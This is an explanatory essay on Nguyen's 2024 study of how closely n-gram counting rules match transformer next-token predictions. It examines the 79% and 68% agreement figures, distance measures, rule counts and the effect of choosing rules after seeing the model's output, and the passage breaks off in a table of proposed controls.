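# What high agreement between n-gram rules and language model predictions shows about competence

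## What the agreement figure is and why its meaning is disputed

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a small piece of text) at a time. Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network, and researchers only partly understand how they arrive at their predictions. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tried to describe these predictions with much simpler rules, based on counts of which words followed which in the model's training data. The best-fitting rule and the model had the same most likely next token in 79% of cases on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4, and in 68% of cases on Wikipedia. The models were small, with 160 million parameters (adjustable numbers) for TinyStories and 1.4 billion for Wikipedia.

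Those percentages look high, but it is unclear whether they reflect properties of the models or mostly properties of children's stories and encyclopedia articles.

### What a top-1 match keeps and discards

A token is the unit of text a language model predicts. It can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Common words are usually one token each, and rarer words are split into several. In one of Nguyen's test stories, "rhinoceros" is split into "rh", "in", "oc" and "eros". The context is the tokens that come before the one being predicted.

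For any context, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which contained about 33,000 tokens in Nguyen's experiments. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. In the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A sensible distribution gives a good deal of probability to "blue" or "clear" and almost none to "refrigerator".

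Top-1 agreement compares the most likely token in each of two such distributions. The agreement figure is the share of cases in which the two tokens are the same. (If several tokens tie for first place, Nguyen gives partial credit.) Nothing below first place affects the figure, as an example with invented numbers shows. The context is "the tired dog", and for simplicity only five tokens can follow.

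| Next token | Model | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| slept | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| lay | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| sat | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| barked | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| ran | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

Rule A and the model agree because both give "slept" the highest probability, although Rule A puts nearly all its probability on that verb and the model spreads its probability over all five. Rule B is almost a copy of the model, but it counts as a disagreement because it gives "lay" a slightly higher probability than "slept". The variational distance, half the summed absolute difference between two distributions, is 0.60 between the model and Rule A and 0.02 between the model and Rule B, so by this measure Rule B is closer to the model.

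A top-1 comparison tests counting rules where they work best, on the most likely next word. *The COUNT* (2026) describes a method for feeding word-sequence counts into a language model. The method keeps only the few most frequent continuations of each sequence, because predictions from counts are more robust for these than for rarer ones.

Agreement is also different from accuracy, though Nguyen's paper uses "top-1 accuracy" for both. Agreement compares a rule's prediction with the model's, while accuracy compares a prediction with the actual next token in the text. The TinyStories model has an accuracy of 69.6%, so about three in ten of its top predictions are wrong. A rule that makes the same wrong prediction still counts as agreeing with the model.

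### Why counting needs short contexts

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens: "want to" is a 2-gram, or bigram, and "want to eat" is a 3-gram. An n-gram model predicts the next token from the n − 1 tokens before it, using nothing but counts:

probability of token t after context c = (times c followed by t occurs) / (times c occurs)

Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with 9,332 sentences from users of a restaurant information system in Berkeley. Here are some of their counts, with whole words as the units.

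| Word | Occurrences | then "want" | then "to" | then "eat" | then "food" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 2,533 | 827 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| want | 927 | 0 | 608 | 1 | 6 |
| to | 2,417 | 0 | 4 | 686 | 0 |
| chinese | 158 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 |

After "want", the probability of "to" is 608/927, or about 0.66, which makes "to" the top choice. It would be the top choice whatever came before "want", because a bigram model uses only one word of context.

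Longer sequences carry more information, but a corpus contains fewer examples of each. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, 29,066 of them different. That vocabulary allows about 844 million pairs and 7 × 10¹⁷ sequences of four, and Shakespeare used almost none of them. Jurafsky and Martin find that only five different words and a full stop follow "It cannot be" in the whole corpus.

Far larger corpora raise the limit only a little. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) compared newer human writing with the Pile, a training set of 334 billion tokens. About 5% of the 2-grams and 98% of the 10-grams in the new text were missing from the Pile. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) took each token in a set of held-out documents and looked for the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in 360 billion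 tokens of training text. The median run was six tokens long.

A transformer can use a context of hundreds or thousands of tokens. A counting rule has to cut the context down until it matches something in the training data. Nguyen's rules use at most the seven most recent tokens, and may drop some of these or replace them with wildcards. Neither the rules nor the model can predict the next token in new text just by looking up the whole context in the training data, so both have to generalise from partial matches of some kind. It is an open question how much more the model does than the rules.

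### Two readings of the same number

On one reading, the model is largely a store of surface statistics about which tokens tend to follow which. If a rule with seven tokens of context reproduces about four in five of the model's choices, the model might mostly be doing what the rule does. This would matter because, as Merrill and colleagues point out, theories of language understanding often rest on compositionality, the capacity to express endlessly many meanings by combining a limited stock of words. A model that mostly copied stretches of its training data would seem to lack that capacity.

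Other measurements appear to support the same conclusion. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 saved training stages of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities the models gave to words: the word's frequency, its n-gram probability, and how close it is in meaning to the words before it.

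On the rival reading, agreement is high because much ordinary writing is predictable by simple means, so any decent predictor will often choose the same token as a counting rule, however it works inside. Michaelov and colleagues explain their own result in a similar way. A word that has often followed a sequence is likely to follow it again, so a model may learn n-gram-like predictions because its task rewards them. This is true even of models that also learn a great deal else, so a close fit to n-grams is unsurprising.

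Liu and colleagues measured how well n-gram counts predict text without a neural network. A 5-gram model correctly predicted 29% of the tokens in human-written documents, and a rule that used the longest matching run predicted 47%. A predictor that never made a mistake would therefore agree with the longest-match rule on at least 47% of those tokens, and that agreement would be no reason to call it a store of surface statistics. The percentage for children's stories will differ, but there too, some of the agreement between a rule and a good model occurs only because both are right.

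Both readings can be partly true, since a model could be shallow and the text also easy. We would expect high agreement in either case, so the figure alone cannot settle the matter.

### Description and explanation

Nguyen makes a weaker claim than the surface-statistics reading requires. The paper distinguishes describing a model's predictions from explaining them, and the 79% and 68% figures are results about description. A description only has to supply some available rule that fits each prediction, and that rule can be chosen after the model has answered. An explanation gives reasons for the predictions, so it can be used to predict when a particular rule will fit.

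A second pair of terms, form and selection, makes the same distinction. Form is how a prediction depends on its context. For example, a prediction after "the tired dog" might match the counts of what follows those exact three words, or of what follows "the", any word, and "dog". Selection is which of these forms fits a given prediction. Nguyen hoped that the form might be simple even if the selection stayed complex and hidden.

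One test story, about a rhinoceros called Roxy, illustrates this. After "Roxy loved to", the rule closest to the model matches a full stop, any one token, and then "loved to". The rule and the model both have "play" as their top choice, which counts as agreement even though the story has "climb". A few tokens later, after "She", the closest rule matches "loved to climb", any one token, and then "She". This time the rule's top choice is the word in the story, but the model's top choice is "would". The method doesn't specify beforehand which pattern to use in each place, so it is weak as a forecast of the model's predictions.

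Much of the model's ability could lie in selecting which part of the context to use. Suppose that at one point in a story only the last word matters, and at another a name several tokens back. A model that responds to the right part each time has solved a real problem. The search for the best-fitting rule picks whichever rule best matches the model's output, so it doesn't have to solve that problem itself.

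Nguyen leaves explanation to future work and does not treat the rules as a full account of what language models do. State-of-the-art models, Nguyen writes, "go well beyond invoking N-gram rules". The example is a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, which requires more than literal associations between tokens.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, and the distinction bears on what any such score can show. Competence is the knowledge that explains an ability, and performance is the behaviour on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes this as the difference between what a system knows and what it does. Talk of knowledge may seem to assume that machines can know things, so Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric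 bias in language model evaluation*, avoid the word. For them, performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Good performance and competence can each occur without the other. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a student who knows the subject but panics can perform badly.

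Their example from arithmetic is close to the n-gram case. A system that relies on a giant table of memorised sums is not competent at addition, because it cannot handle a sum outside the table. A system that has learned a general algorithm can be competent, even if no human adds that way. If both systems are tested only on sums in the table, they agree on every item and both score perfectly, so finding out which one has the algorithm requires testing them on sums outside the table.

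The analogy is imperfect, since n-gram rules with dropped tokens and wildcards can handle many contexts that never occurred in training, which a plain lookup table could not. But it does show the need to look at new cases, because competence here means an ability that extends to them. The agreement figure measures only how often the rules and the model made the same prediction on a sample of text. If the model has an ability that the rules lack, it will show mainly on tokens that the n-gram counts predict poorly, and those may be a small share of the sample.

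A low figure would be no easier to interpret. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that passing or failing a single test does not prove that a capacity is present or absent. Departing from the rules is also not in itself an achievement, since a badly trained model does so too.

Whether the agreement shows that language models are doing "mere statistics" therefore depends on how Nguyen arrived at the figures, and on how much of the agreement comes from choosing the rule after seeing the model's prediction and how much from easy tokens. It also depends on the remaining disagreements, the trend as models become more capable, and the evidence on whether a model computes the rule it agrees with.

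## Rebuilding the 79 and 68 percent figures

For every token in a held-out text, Nguyen's procedure searches a fixed collection of counting rules for the one whose prediction is closest to the model's next-token distribution. It then compares that rule's top choice with the model's.

### From a context to a rule

Each rule starts from a template, which gives an instruction for each of the most recent tokens, up to seven of them: keep the token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard. Applying the template to a context produces a pattern, and the rule's prediction comes from the places in the training data where that pattern occurs. Nguyen defines it as

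R(t|C) = #{pattern, then t} / #{pattern, then any token}

where C is the context, t is a possible next token and # is the number of occurrences in the training data. If the template keeps every token, this is the ordinary n-gram formula.

Dropping a token from the context makes its neighbors adjacent, while replacing it with a wildcard keeps its position and lets any one token fill it. Dropping "tired" from "the tired dog" gives the pattern "the dog". Replacing "tired" with a wildcard gives "the * dog", which matches "the brown dog" and "the furry dog" but not "the dog".

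Nguyen modelled the three instructions loosely on attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on some earlier tokens more than others. Keeping a token corresponds to attending to it, and dropping it to ignoring it. The wildcard is for positions where the exact word makes little difference, as when the same things tend to follow "the tired dog" and "the brown dog". It is crude because it pools every token that ever filled the position, not only similar adjectives. The parallel with attention is only a motivation, and no step of the procedure uses the model's internals.

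This example applies the formula to the four-token context "Soon the tired dog" and three templates. The counts are invented, and for simplicity there are only four possible next tokens.

| Template | Pattern | Matches | then "slept" | then "lay" | then "barked" | then "ran" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep, keep, keep, keep | Soon the tired dog | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| drop, keep, drop, keep | the dog | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 | 600 |
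| drop, keep, wildcard, keep | the (any token) dog | 500 | 170 | 120 | 105 | 105 |

The full context is the most specific pattern, but it has only four matches, too few to show whether "slept" or "lay" is more likely. Dropping "Soon" and "tired" gives 2,000 matches, but most are about dogs that aren't tired. The wildcard pattern gives "slept" a probability of 170/500, or 0.34.

### Choosing the closest rule

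Nguyen mainly measures closeness by variational distance, the share of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Some results use the L-infinity distance instead, the largest difference in probability for any single token. Here are both distances for the example, with an invented distribution for the model.

| | slept | lay | barked | ran | Variational distance | L-infinity distance |
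|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | | |
| Soon the tired dog | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| the dog | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| the (any token) dog | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The rule that keeps the full context is closest by variational distance, and two tokens tie for its top choice. Nguyen scores ties by dividing the number of tokens that are a top choice of both rule and model by the number that are a top choice of either. Only one of the two tokens, "slept", is also the model's top choice, so this prediction scores 0.5. The wildcard rule is closest by L-infinity distance, and its only top choice is "slept", so the same prediction scores 1.

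The example also shows that the procedure doesn't maximise agreement. It selects the rule closest to the model's prediction, which can differ from the model in its top choice even when a slightly more distant rule matches. A search for any rule with the model's top choice would therefore score at least as high as Nguyen's figures, and probably higher.

Variational distance is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which distribution comes first, and it never exceeds 1, so a few very bad matches cannot dominate the average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure in machine learning, can be infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability in the other. This problem would arise constantly with counting rules, which give zero probability to any token that never followed the pattern.

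Nguyen points out a weakness of the L-infinity distance. If two distributions both spread their probability thinly over many tokens, no single difference can be large, even if the distributions have little in common. Suppose one spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens and the other over 100 different tokens. Their L-infinity distance is 0.01, which looks like a close match, but their variational distance is 1, the maximum.

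### Three rulesets and a baseline

Nguyen ran the search with three collections of rules, or rulesets. The suffix rules use only an unbroken run of the most recent tokens, like ordinary n-gram models of different lengths. The subgram rules include these and can also drop tokens from anywhere in the context. The full ruleset, called "all", adds wildcards. In the example, "Soon the tired dog" is a suffix pattern, "the dog" requires the subgram rules, and the wildcard pattern is only in the full ruleset.

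Nguyen's baseline was a single backoff rule, which works like the longest-match rule that Liu and colleagues tested but looks back at most seven tokens. The context and the training data determine which run of tokens it uses, regardless of the model's prediction.

### The models and the test text

Nguyen trained the models from scratch, so Nguyen could count n-grams in exactly the text they had learned from. The TinyStories model has 160 million parameters in 12 layers and was trained on four passes through 480 million tokens of stories. Nguyen used repeated passes to give all the n-gram statistics a fair chance of being learned, because the size of the training updates varies and a single pass would leave some stories with only small ones. The Wikipedia model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and was trained on one pass through 4.4 billion tokens.

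Before training, Nguyen joined the documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens. The n-gram counts come from these sequences, so a phrase split by a cut isn't counted. Google DeepMind's *transformer_ngrams* (2024), the paper's public repository of rule data, therefore advises anyone repeating the comparison to train a model on the supplied dataset, run it on the supplied test tokens, and compare its predictions with the rules.

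Nguyen calculated the agreement figures from 100 random stories in the TinyStories validation set, about 22,000 tokens in all, and ten held-out Wikipedia sequences of 2,048 tokens each. If every token were an independent draw, the margin of error for each figure would be about 0.6 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, especially for the Wikipedia figure, because tokens from the same story or article are not independent and ten sequences cover only a tiny part of Wikipedia's subject matter.

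### Agreement at seven tokens of context

The table below shows the percentages of agreement with up to seven tokens of context. The column headings give the distance Nguyen used to choose the closest rule.

| Rules | TinyStories, variational | TinyStories, L-infinity | Wikipedia, variational | Wikipedia, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.0 | 78.9 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Subgram | 71.1 | 71.2 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
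| Suffix | 65.6 | 65.2 | 52.8 | 52.7 |
| Backoff | 56.7 | 56.7 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

The 79% and 68% in the paper's abstract are the rounded L-infinity results for the full ruleset. With variational distance, the measure Nguyen prefers for most of the paper, they would be 78% and 65%. The choice of measure makes less difference for the smaller rulesets, and none for backoff, which involves no search.

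Moving from backoff to the full ruleset raises agreement by more than 20 points on both datasets, though some of that gain may come from having more rules to choose from after seeing the model's output.

Agreement also depends on how many recent tokens the rules can use. These are the percentages for the full ruleset and for backoff, using variational distance for TinyStories and L-infinity distance for Wikipedia.

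| Tokens of context | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, all | 30.0 | 44.8 | 54.3 | 62.4 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| TinyStories, backoff | 30.0 | 42.5 | 48.7 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Wikipedia, all | 24.3 | 39.7 | 49.8 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia, backoff | 24.3 | 36.8 | 42.9 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 43.8 | 43.9 |

On Wikipedia, backoff stops improving after four tokens, but the full ruleset still gains more than three points from the seventh. On TinyStories, the seventh token adds four points. There is no evidence here that 79% and 68% are natural limits, and an eighth token would probably have raised both by adding more patterns to the search.

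The difference between the two headline figures is hard to interpret because the experiments differ in much more than the kind of text. The Wikipedia model is almost nine times larger and was trained on about nine times as much text, but for one pass instead of four. Model size probably doesn't explain the gap, because the L-infinity figures changed by less than a point when Nguyen trained models of other sizes. Nguyen suggests that Wikipedia's greater complexity makes it harder to predict, but that its larger training set has the opposite effect because it contains more n-grams for the rules to match.

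### Comparing agreement with accuracy

The Wikipedia model is 54.9% accurate on the ten test sequences, compared with 69.6% for the TinyStories model on its stories. In both cases, the closest rule agrees with the model more often than the model predicts the text correctly. Nguyen calls the 78% "perhaps a remarkably high figure" given the model's accuracy.

Accuracy may not be the right yardstick, however. A story can continue in many ways, which limits how often any predictor can match the actual text. Agreement has no such limit, because the target is the model's own top choice. An exact copy of the TinyStories model would have an accuracy of 69.6% and an agreement of 100%. The rules agree with the model more often than they match the text, which shows that they capture something about the model's choices beyond what the text would reveal. It doesn't show whether 78% is a high or low score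 for a search of this kind.

### How rules can agree and still misplace a quarter of the probability

The rules look like a weaker match when measured by the mean variational distance between the model's prediction and the closest rule's. For the full ruleset, this distance is 0.274 on the children's stories in TinyStories and 0.388 on Wikipedia. On average, more than a quarter of the closest rule's probability would have to move to match the model on TinyStories, and almost two-fifths on Wikipedia.

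| Rules, up to seven tokens | Mean variational distance, TinyStories | Mean variational distance, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.274 | 0.388 |
| Subgram | 0.335 | 0.440 |
| Suffix | 0.381 | 0.483 |
| Backoff | 0.466 | 0.600 |

High agreement is compatible with these distances because the top choice can stay the same when the rest of the distribution changes a lot. Suppose the model gives "play" a probability of 0.70 and the runner-up 0.10. For a rule to rank them equally, it has to move at least 0.30 of probability, which makes the variational distance at least 0.30. In general, a rule can have a different top choice only if its distance from the model is at least half the model's lead. At a distance of 0.274, agreement is certain whenever the model's top token leads by more than about 0.55. With a smaller lead, the rule may still agree, but the distance doesn't guarantee it.

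Some of the misplaced probability must also come from predictions where the rule and model disagree, but the averages alone do not determine how much. On TinyStories, 22% of the predictions count as disagreements. If all of these had the maximum distance of 1, the agreeing predictions would still need an average distance of about 0.07 to produce the overall mean of 0.274. If the disagreements all had almost no distance, the agreeing predictions would average about 0.35. The true average for agreeing predictions is between these two values, so an agreeing rule could on average match the model's distribution well or rather poorly.

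The rules' predictions differ from the model's partly because many rules rest on very few examples. For a story about Roxy the rhinoceros, Nguyen reports the number of matches behind the closest rule at each of 56 positions. There are more than two million at the opening and 279,605 after "Roxy loved to", but 12 of the 56 rules have five matches or fewer, and four have only one. A rule with one match gives a probability of 1 to whatever token came next in that match, even if the model spreads probability over several tokens.

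The mean L-infinity distance for the full ruleset is 0.170 on TinyStories and 0.150 on Wikipedia, so by this measure the rules appear to fit the Wikipedia model slightly better, although they agree with it less often. A likely reason is that, as described above, even a poor rule can have a small L-infinity distance when the model spreads its probability over many continuations, as it often must in an encyclopedia article.

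### Counting the rules

The number of rules matters because a search over more rules has more chances to find a match. Nguyen's paper lists 2, 5, 13, 34, 89, 233 and 378 distinct rules in the full ruleset for maximum context lengths of one to seven tokens. The last number appears to be wrong, since the paper's definition gives 610.

The small cases can be worked out by hand. A template that begins by dropping a token or replacing it with a wildcard is equivalent to a shorter template, so only templates that begin by keeping a token are new.

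- With no context at all, there is one rule, which always predicts from the overall frequency of each token.
- One token of context adds one rule, "keep", which makes 2.
- Two tokens add three rules: "keep, keep", "keep, drop" and "keep, wildcard". That makes 5.
- Three tokens allow nine templates that begin with "keep", but two of them give the same pattern. Applied to "the tired dog", both "keep, drop, wildcard" and "keep, wildcard, drop" produce "the" followed by any one token. Eight new rules remain, which makes 13.

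In longer templates, only the number of drops and the number of wildcards between one kept token and the next matter, not their order. Counting the distinct patterns this way gives these totals.

| Maximum tokens of context | New rules | Total by the definition | Total in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 21 | 34 | 34 |
| 5 | 55 | 89 | 89 |
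| 6 | 144 | 233 | 233 |
| 7 | 377 | 610 | 378 |

The first six totals match the paper. For seven tokens, adding the 377 new rules to the previous 233 gives 610. The paper prints 378, which is 377 plus 1, as if someone had added the new rules to the no-context rule and left out the rules in between.

The worked story suggests, but doesn't prove, that the experiment used more than those 378 rules. After the first two tokens of "rhinoceros", the closest rule in the full ruleset keeps just those two tokens. A ruleset containing only seven-token rules and the no-context rule would not include this two-token rule. The description of Google DeepMind's repository doesn't give the number of rules, so it can't be used to check the figure. The figure is most likely a mistake in a footnote, which would not affect the agreement percentages.

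By the same definition, with seven tokens of context the suffix ruleset has 8 rules and the subgram ruleset has 128, both counting the no-context rule. So the search has 8, 128 or 610 candidates, depending on the ruleset, while backoff has one. These are upper limits for any particular token, because there are fewer than seven tokens of context near the start of a story, and in new text many of the longer patterns have no match in the training data and so produce no prediction.

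## Correcting for rules chosen after seeing the model's answer

With seven tokens of context, Nguyen's search can try up to 610 rules on a single prediction. Nguyen calls the one closest to the model's output the optimal rule. Nobody can identify this rule without that output, so it isn't a predictor.

Backoff is a predictor because it doesn't depend on the model's output. It agrees with the model on 56.7% of tokens in TinyStories and 43.9% in Wikipedia. These are the only agreement figures in Nguyen's paper that measure how well a counting rule predicts the model's choices.

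A result from earlier in training shows how much the optimal rule depends on the model's predictions. Nguyen counted the n-grams once, over the whole training set, and used the same rules at every stage of training. As training went on, the optimal rule's top choice matched the actual next token in the story more often, for every context length above one token. This happened because the model's predictions improved, which led to better rules being selected from the same set.

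### Splitting the score

The full score builds up from backoff in three steps. The table gives the gain at each step, in percentage points, for both distances that Nguyen used to choose the closest rule.

| | TinyStories, variational | TinyStories, L-infinity | Wikipedia, variational | Wikipedia, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff | 56.7 | 56.7 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Choosing afterwards among suffix rules | +8.9 | +8.5 | +8.9 | +8.8 |
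| Allowing dropped tokens | +5.5 | +6.0 | +5.5 | +6.3 |
| Allowing wildcards | +6.9 | +7.7 | +6.7 | +8.7 |
| Full ruleset | 78.0 | 78.9 | 65.0 | 67.7 |

Backoff chooses one of eight rules based on the context. The suffix search chooses from the same eight rules based on the model's output, and the two methods are otherwise identical. Choosing the rule after seeing the output therefore accounts for the search's entire 8.9-point gain over backoff on TinyStories, from 56.7% to 65.6%.

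The other two steps are harder to interpret because each one both makes the rules richer and adds candidates. Dropped tokens lift agreement to 71.1% as the number of candidates grows from 8 to 128, and wildcards lift it to 78.0% as the number grows to 610. We can't tell from Nguyen's tables whether a rule that skips an adjective captures something real about how the model uses its context or is just one more candidate that happens to fit.

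The gain from selection also grows with the number of suffix rules. This table gives the closest suffix rule's agreement minus backoff's, in percentage points, using variational distance.

| Tokens of context | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix rules to choose from | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| TinyStories | 0 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| Wikipedia | 0 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

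On Wikipedia, backoff, which always uses the longest match, stops improving after four tokens of context. The suffix search, which can use or ignore the longer rules, still improves from 50.3% with four tokens to 52.8% with seven.

A better method of choosing the rule in advance could recover some of the 8.9 points, though nobody knows how much. Backoff is crude because it picks a seven-token match that occurs once in the training data over a four-token match that occurs a thousand times. On Wikipedia, its mean L-infinity distance from the model is lowest with three tokens of context, at 0.359, and rises to 0.405 with seven. A rule that required a minimum number of matches might do better, as might one of the established methods for blending n-grams of different lengths, which Nguyen left out for simplicity.

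### Why a larger ruleset always looks closer

Adding rules to the search leaves every old candidate available, so the smallest distance can only fall or stay the same, even if the added rules are nonsense.

Nguyen reports that the mean distance falls as the rulesets grow. The distance could not have gone up, so the direction of the change doesn't support Nguyen's inference that the larger rulesets are better approximations. The size of the fall might support it, but only when compared with the fall from adding the same number of uninformative rules, and Nguyen's paper doesn't include that comparison.

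Top-1 agreement has no such guarantee, because the search selects the rule with the smallest distance from the model's prediction. Suppose the model gives "slept" a probability of 0.40, "lay" 0.35 and "ran" 0.25. A rule that gives them 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 has the same top choice as the model, at a variational distance of 0.20. If a larger ruleset adds a rule that gives them 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, the search will select that rule instead, because its distance is only 0.05. Its top choice is "lay", so it no longer agrees with the model.

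In practice, gains must outnumber such losses, since agreement rose every time the ruleset grew when the context had at least two tokens.

Searching through several rules after seeing the model's answer can easily produce a match by chance. Suppose there are ten candidate rules, each with an independent 10% chance of matching the model's top choice. The chance that all ten miss is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. So there is about a 65% chance that at least one matches, even though no single rule is a good predictor.

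Unlike the toy candidates, Nguyen's rules are far from independent, since they all use counts from the same text and overlapping parts of the same context. If ten candidates always made the same prediction, searching through them would add nothing to the original 10%. Many of Nguyen's rules also do much better than 10% on their own. We therefore can't use the calculation to work out how much of the 78% is due to luck, but it does show that a search can succeed far more often than any of its candidates does alone.

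### The defence against trivial rules

Nguyen anticipates a version of this objection. A ruleset could have one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each giving its own token a probability of 1 in every context (a one-hot distribution). For any prediction, the search would find the rule for the model's top token, so agreement would be 100% even though the rules contain no information about language.

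Nguyen replies that such rules would match the model's top choice but fit its distribution badly. If the model divides its probability evenly between two tokens, a one-hot rule, which puts all its probability on one token, is at a distance of at least 0.5 from the model's distribution. With n equally likely tokens, the distance is at least (n − 1)/n. Small distances should therefore rule out the trivial case, which is why Nguyen reports distances alongside agreement.

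The defence works when the model is undecided but is weak when the model is confident. The distance between a one-hot rule and the model is 1 minus the probability the model gives the rule's token. If the model puts 0.95 on one token, the one-hot rule for that token is only 0.05 away, which looks like an excellent fit.

Nguyen's figures also allow a rough estimate of the trivial ruleset's mean distance, which would be 1 minus the average probability that the model gives to its top choice. Nguyen doesn't report that average. But if the model is well calibrated, so that top choices with a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time, the average will be about the same as the model's accuracy. The accuracy is 69.6% on TinyStories and 54.9% on Wikipedia, so the mean distances would be about 0.30 and 0.45.

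| Mean distance of the closest rule | TinyStories, variational | TinyStories, L-infinity | Wikipedia, variational | Wikipedia, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot rules (estimate) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Suffix | 0.381 | 0.267 | 0.483 | 0.238 |
| Subgram | 0.335 | 0.225 | 0.440 | 0.198 |
| All | 0.274 | 0.170 | 0.388 | 0.150 |

The trivial ruleset would be closer to the model in variational distance than the suffix rules on both datasets, and about as close as the full ruleset on TinyStories. This estimate depends on calibration, which Nguyen didn't measure, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, a mean variational distance of 0.274 is too high to show that the rules are much better than one-hot guesses picked with knowledge of the answer.

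The defence is stronger under L-infinity distance, where the full ruleset is clearly closer to the model's predictions than the one-hot rules are. This partly supports the 79% and 68% figures, which come from L-infinity searches. But L-infinity is also the more lenient of the two distances when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

Ruleset size also favours Nguyen, whose full ruleset has only 610 rules, while the trivial ruleset needs 32,678, one for each token in the vocabulary. Nguyen's rules also depend on the context, so the search can't produce an arbitrary token.

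### Rules that rest on one or two matches

A counting rule becomes one-hot whenever its pattern has a single match in the training data, though nobody proposed one-hot rules as a serious description of a language model. In Nguyen's story about Roxy the rhinoceros, nine of the 56 optimal rules from the full ruleset have one or two matches. When Nguyen searched the same story using only suffix rules, four optimal rules had so few matches.

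At some positions the larger search gave up a well-supported rule for one with almost no support. Here are three of them.

| Story so far | Closest suffix rule | Its matches | Its top choice | Closest rule in the full ruleset | Its matches | Its top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She climbed trees, rocks, | trees, rocks, | 148 | and | She climbed rocks | 1 | and |
| never seen anything like it before | had never seen anything like it before | 4,529 | full stop | anything like before | 2 | full stop |
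| found an icy hill. She had | hill. She had | 97 | a | an icy (any two tokens) She had | 1 | never |

In the first example, the model's top choice is "and", which is natural in a list. The winning rule drops "trees" and both commas, which removes the list. The remaining words, "She climbed rocks", occur once in the training data, followed by "and". This rule is a much worse explanation of why "and" is likely here than the suffix rule it replaced.

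The second example probably shows the weakness of the defence against one-hot rules. If the model was almost certain of a full stop, a rule that gives the full stop a probability of 1 would be closer to the model's prediction than a rule based on 4,529 matches, a few of which continued differently.

In the third example, switching from the suffix rule to the full ruleset changes the score. The model's top choice is "never". The suffix rule has 97 matches and its top choice is "a", so it disagrees with the model. The full ruleset contains a pattern that occurs once in 480 million tokens and is followed by "never", so the prediction now counts as an agreement.

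The full ruleset sometimes selects a rule with more matches. After "in a big forest, there", for example, it replaces a suffix rule that has 2,725 matches with a wildcard rule that has 22,610. A single match can also be good evidence if it comes from a very similar sentence. One story is too little to show how much of the 78% depends on rules with very few matches, but repeating the search with a minimum number of matches would be an easy way to find out.

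### How much information the choice of rule carries

Another way to measure the search's advantage is to ask how much information the choice of rule could pass from the model to the rule's prediction. The unit is the bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Naming one of 8 suffix rules takes up to 3 bits, naming one of 128 subgram rules takes up to 7, and naming one of 610 takes up to 9.3. (With the 378 rules that Nguyen's footnote gives, it would be 8.6.)

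For comparison, the TinyStories model has an average loss of 1.11 nats, or about 1.6 bits, per token. This is the average information needed to specify the actual next token, given the model's predictions. For the Wikipedia model it is about 3.3 bits. So the label of the winning rule can hold several times as much information as is needed to identify the next token from a good model's predictions.

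But the real amount must be less than 9.3 bits. Many of the 610 rules have the same top choice on any given token, so choosing between them often doesn't affect agreement. Some have no match in the training data and can't be chosen. Some rules also probably win much more often than others, which reduces the average number of bits needed to identify the winner. If one rule won 60% of the time and the other 609 shared the rest equally, identifying the winner would take 4.7 bits on average, and fewer if the context helped predict which rule would win.

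The two quantities also measure different things, since the loss concerns the actual text and the search looks for a rule that matches the model's prediction. We can't use the comparison to calculate how many points to subtract from the 78%, but it does show that the choice of rule is more than a minor detail. A full description of a prediction has to include which rule applies, and the agreement figure doesn't count the information needed to specify that rule.

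### Tests that would isolate the effect of selection

Four controls would help to separate a real fit between rules and model from the effect of searching.

| Control | What it would show | Done for Nguyen's rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose each rule from the context alone | How well the rules predict the model | Only in the form of backoff |
| Choose the rule using one training run and score it on another | How much the search fits the quirks of one run | In part |
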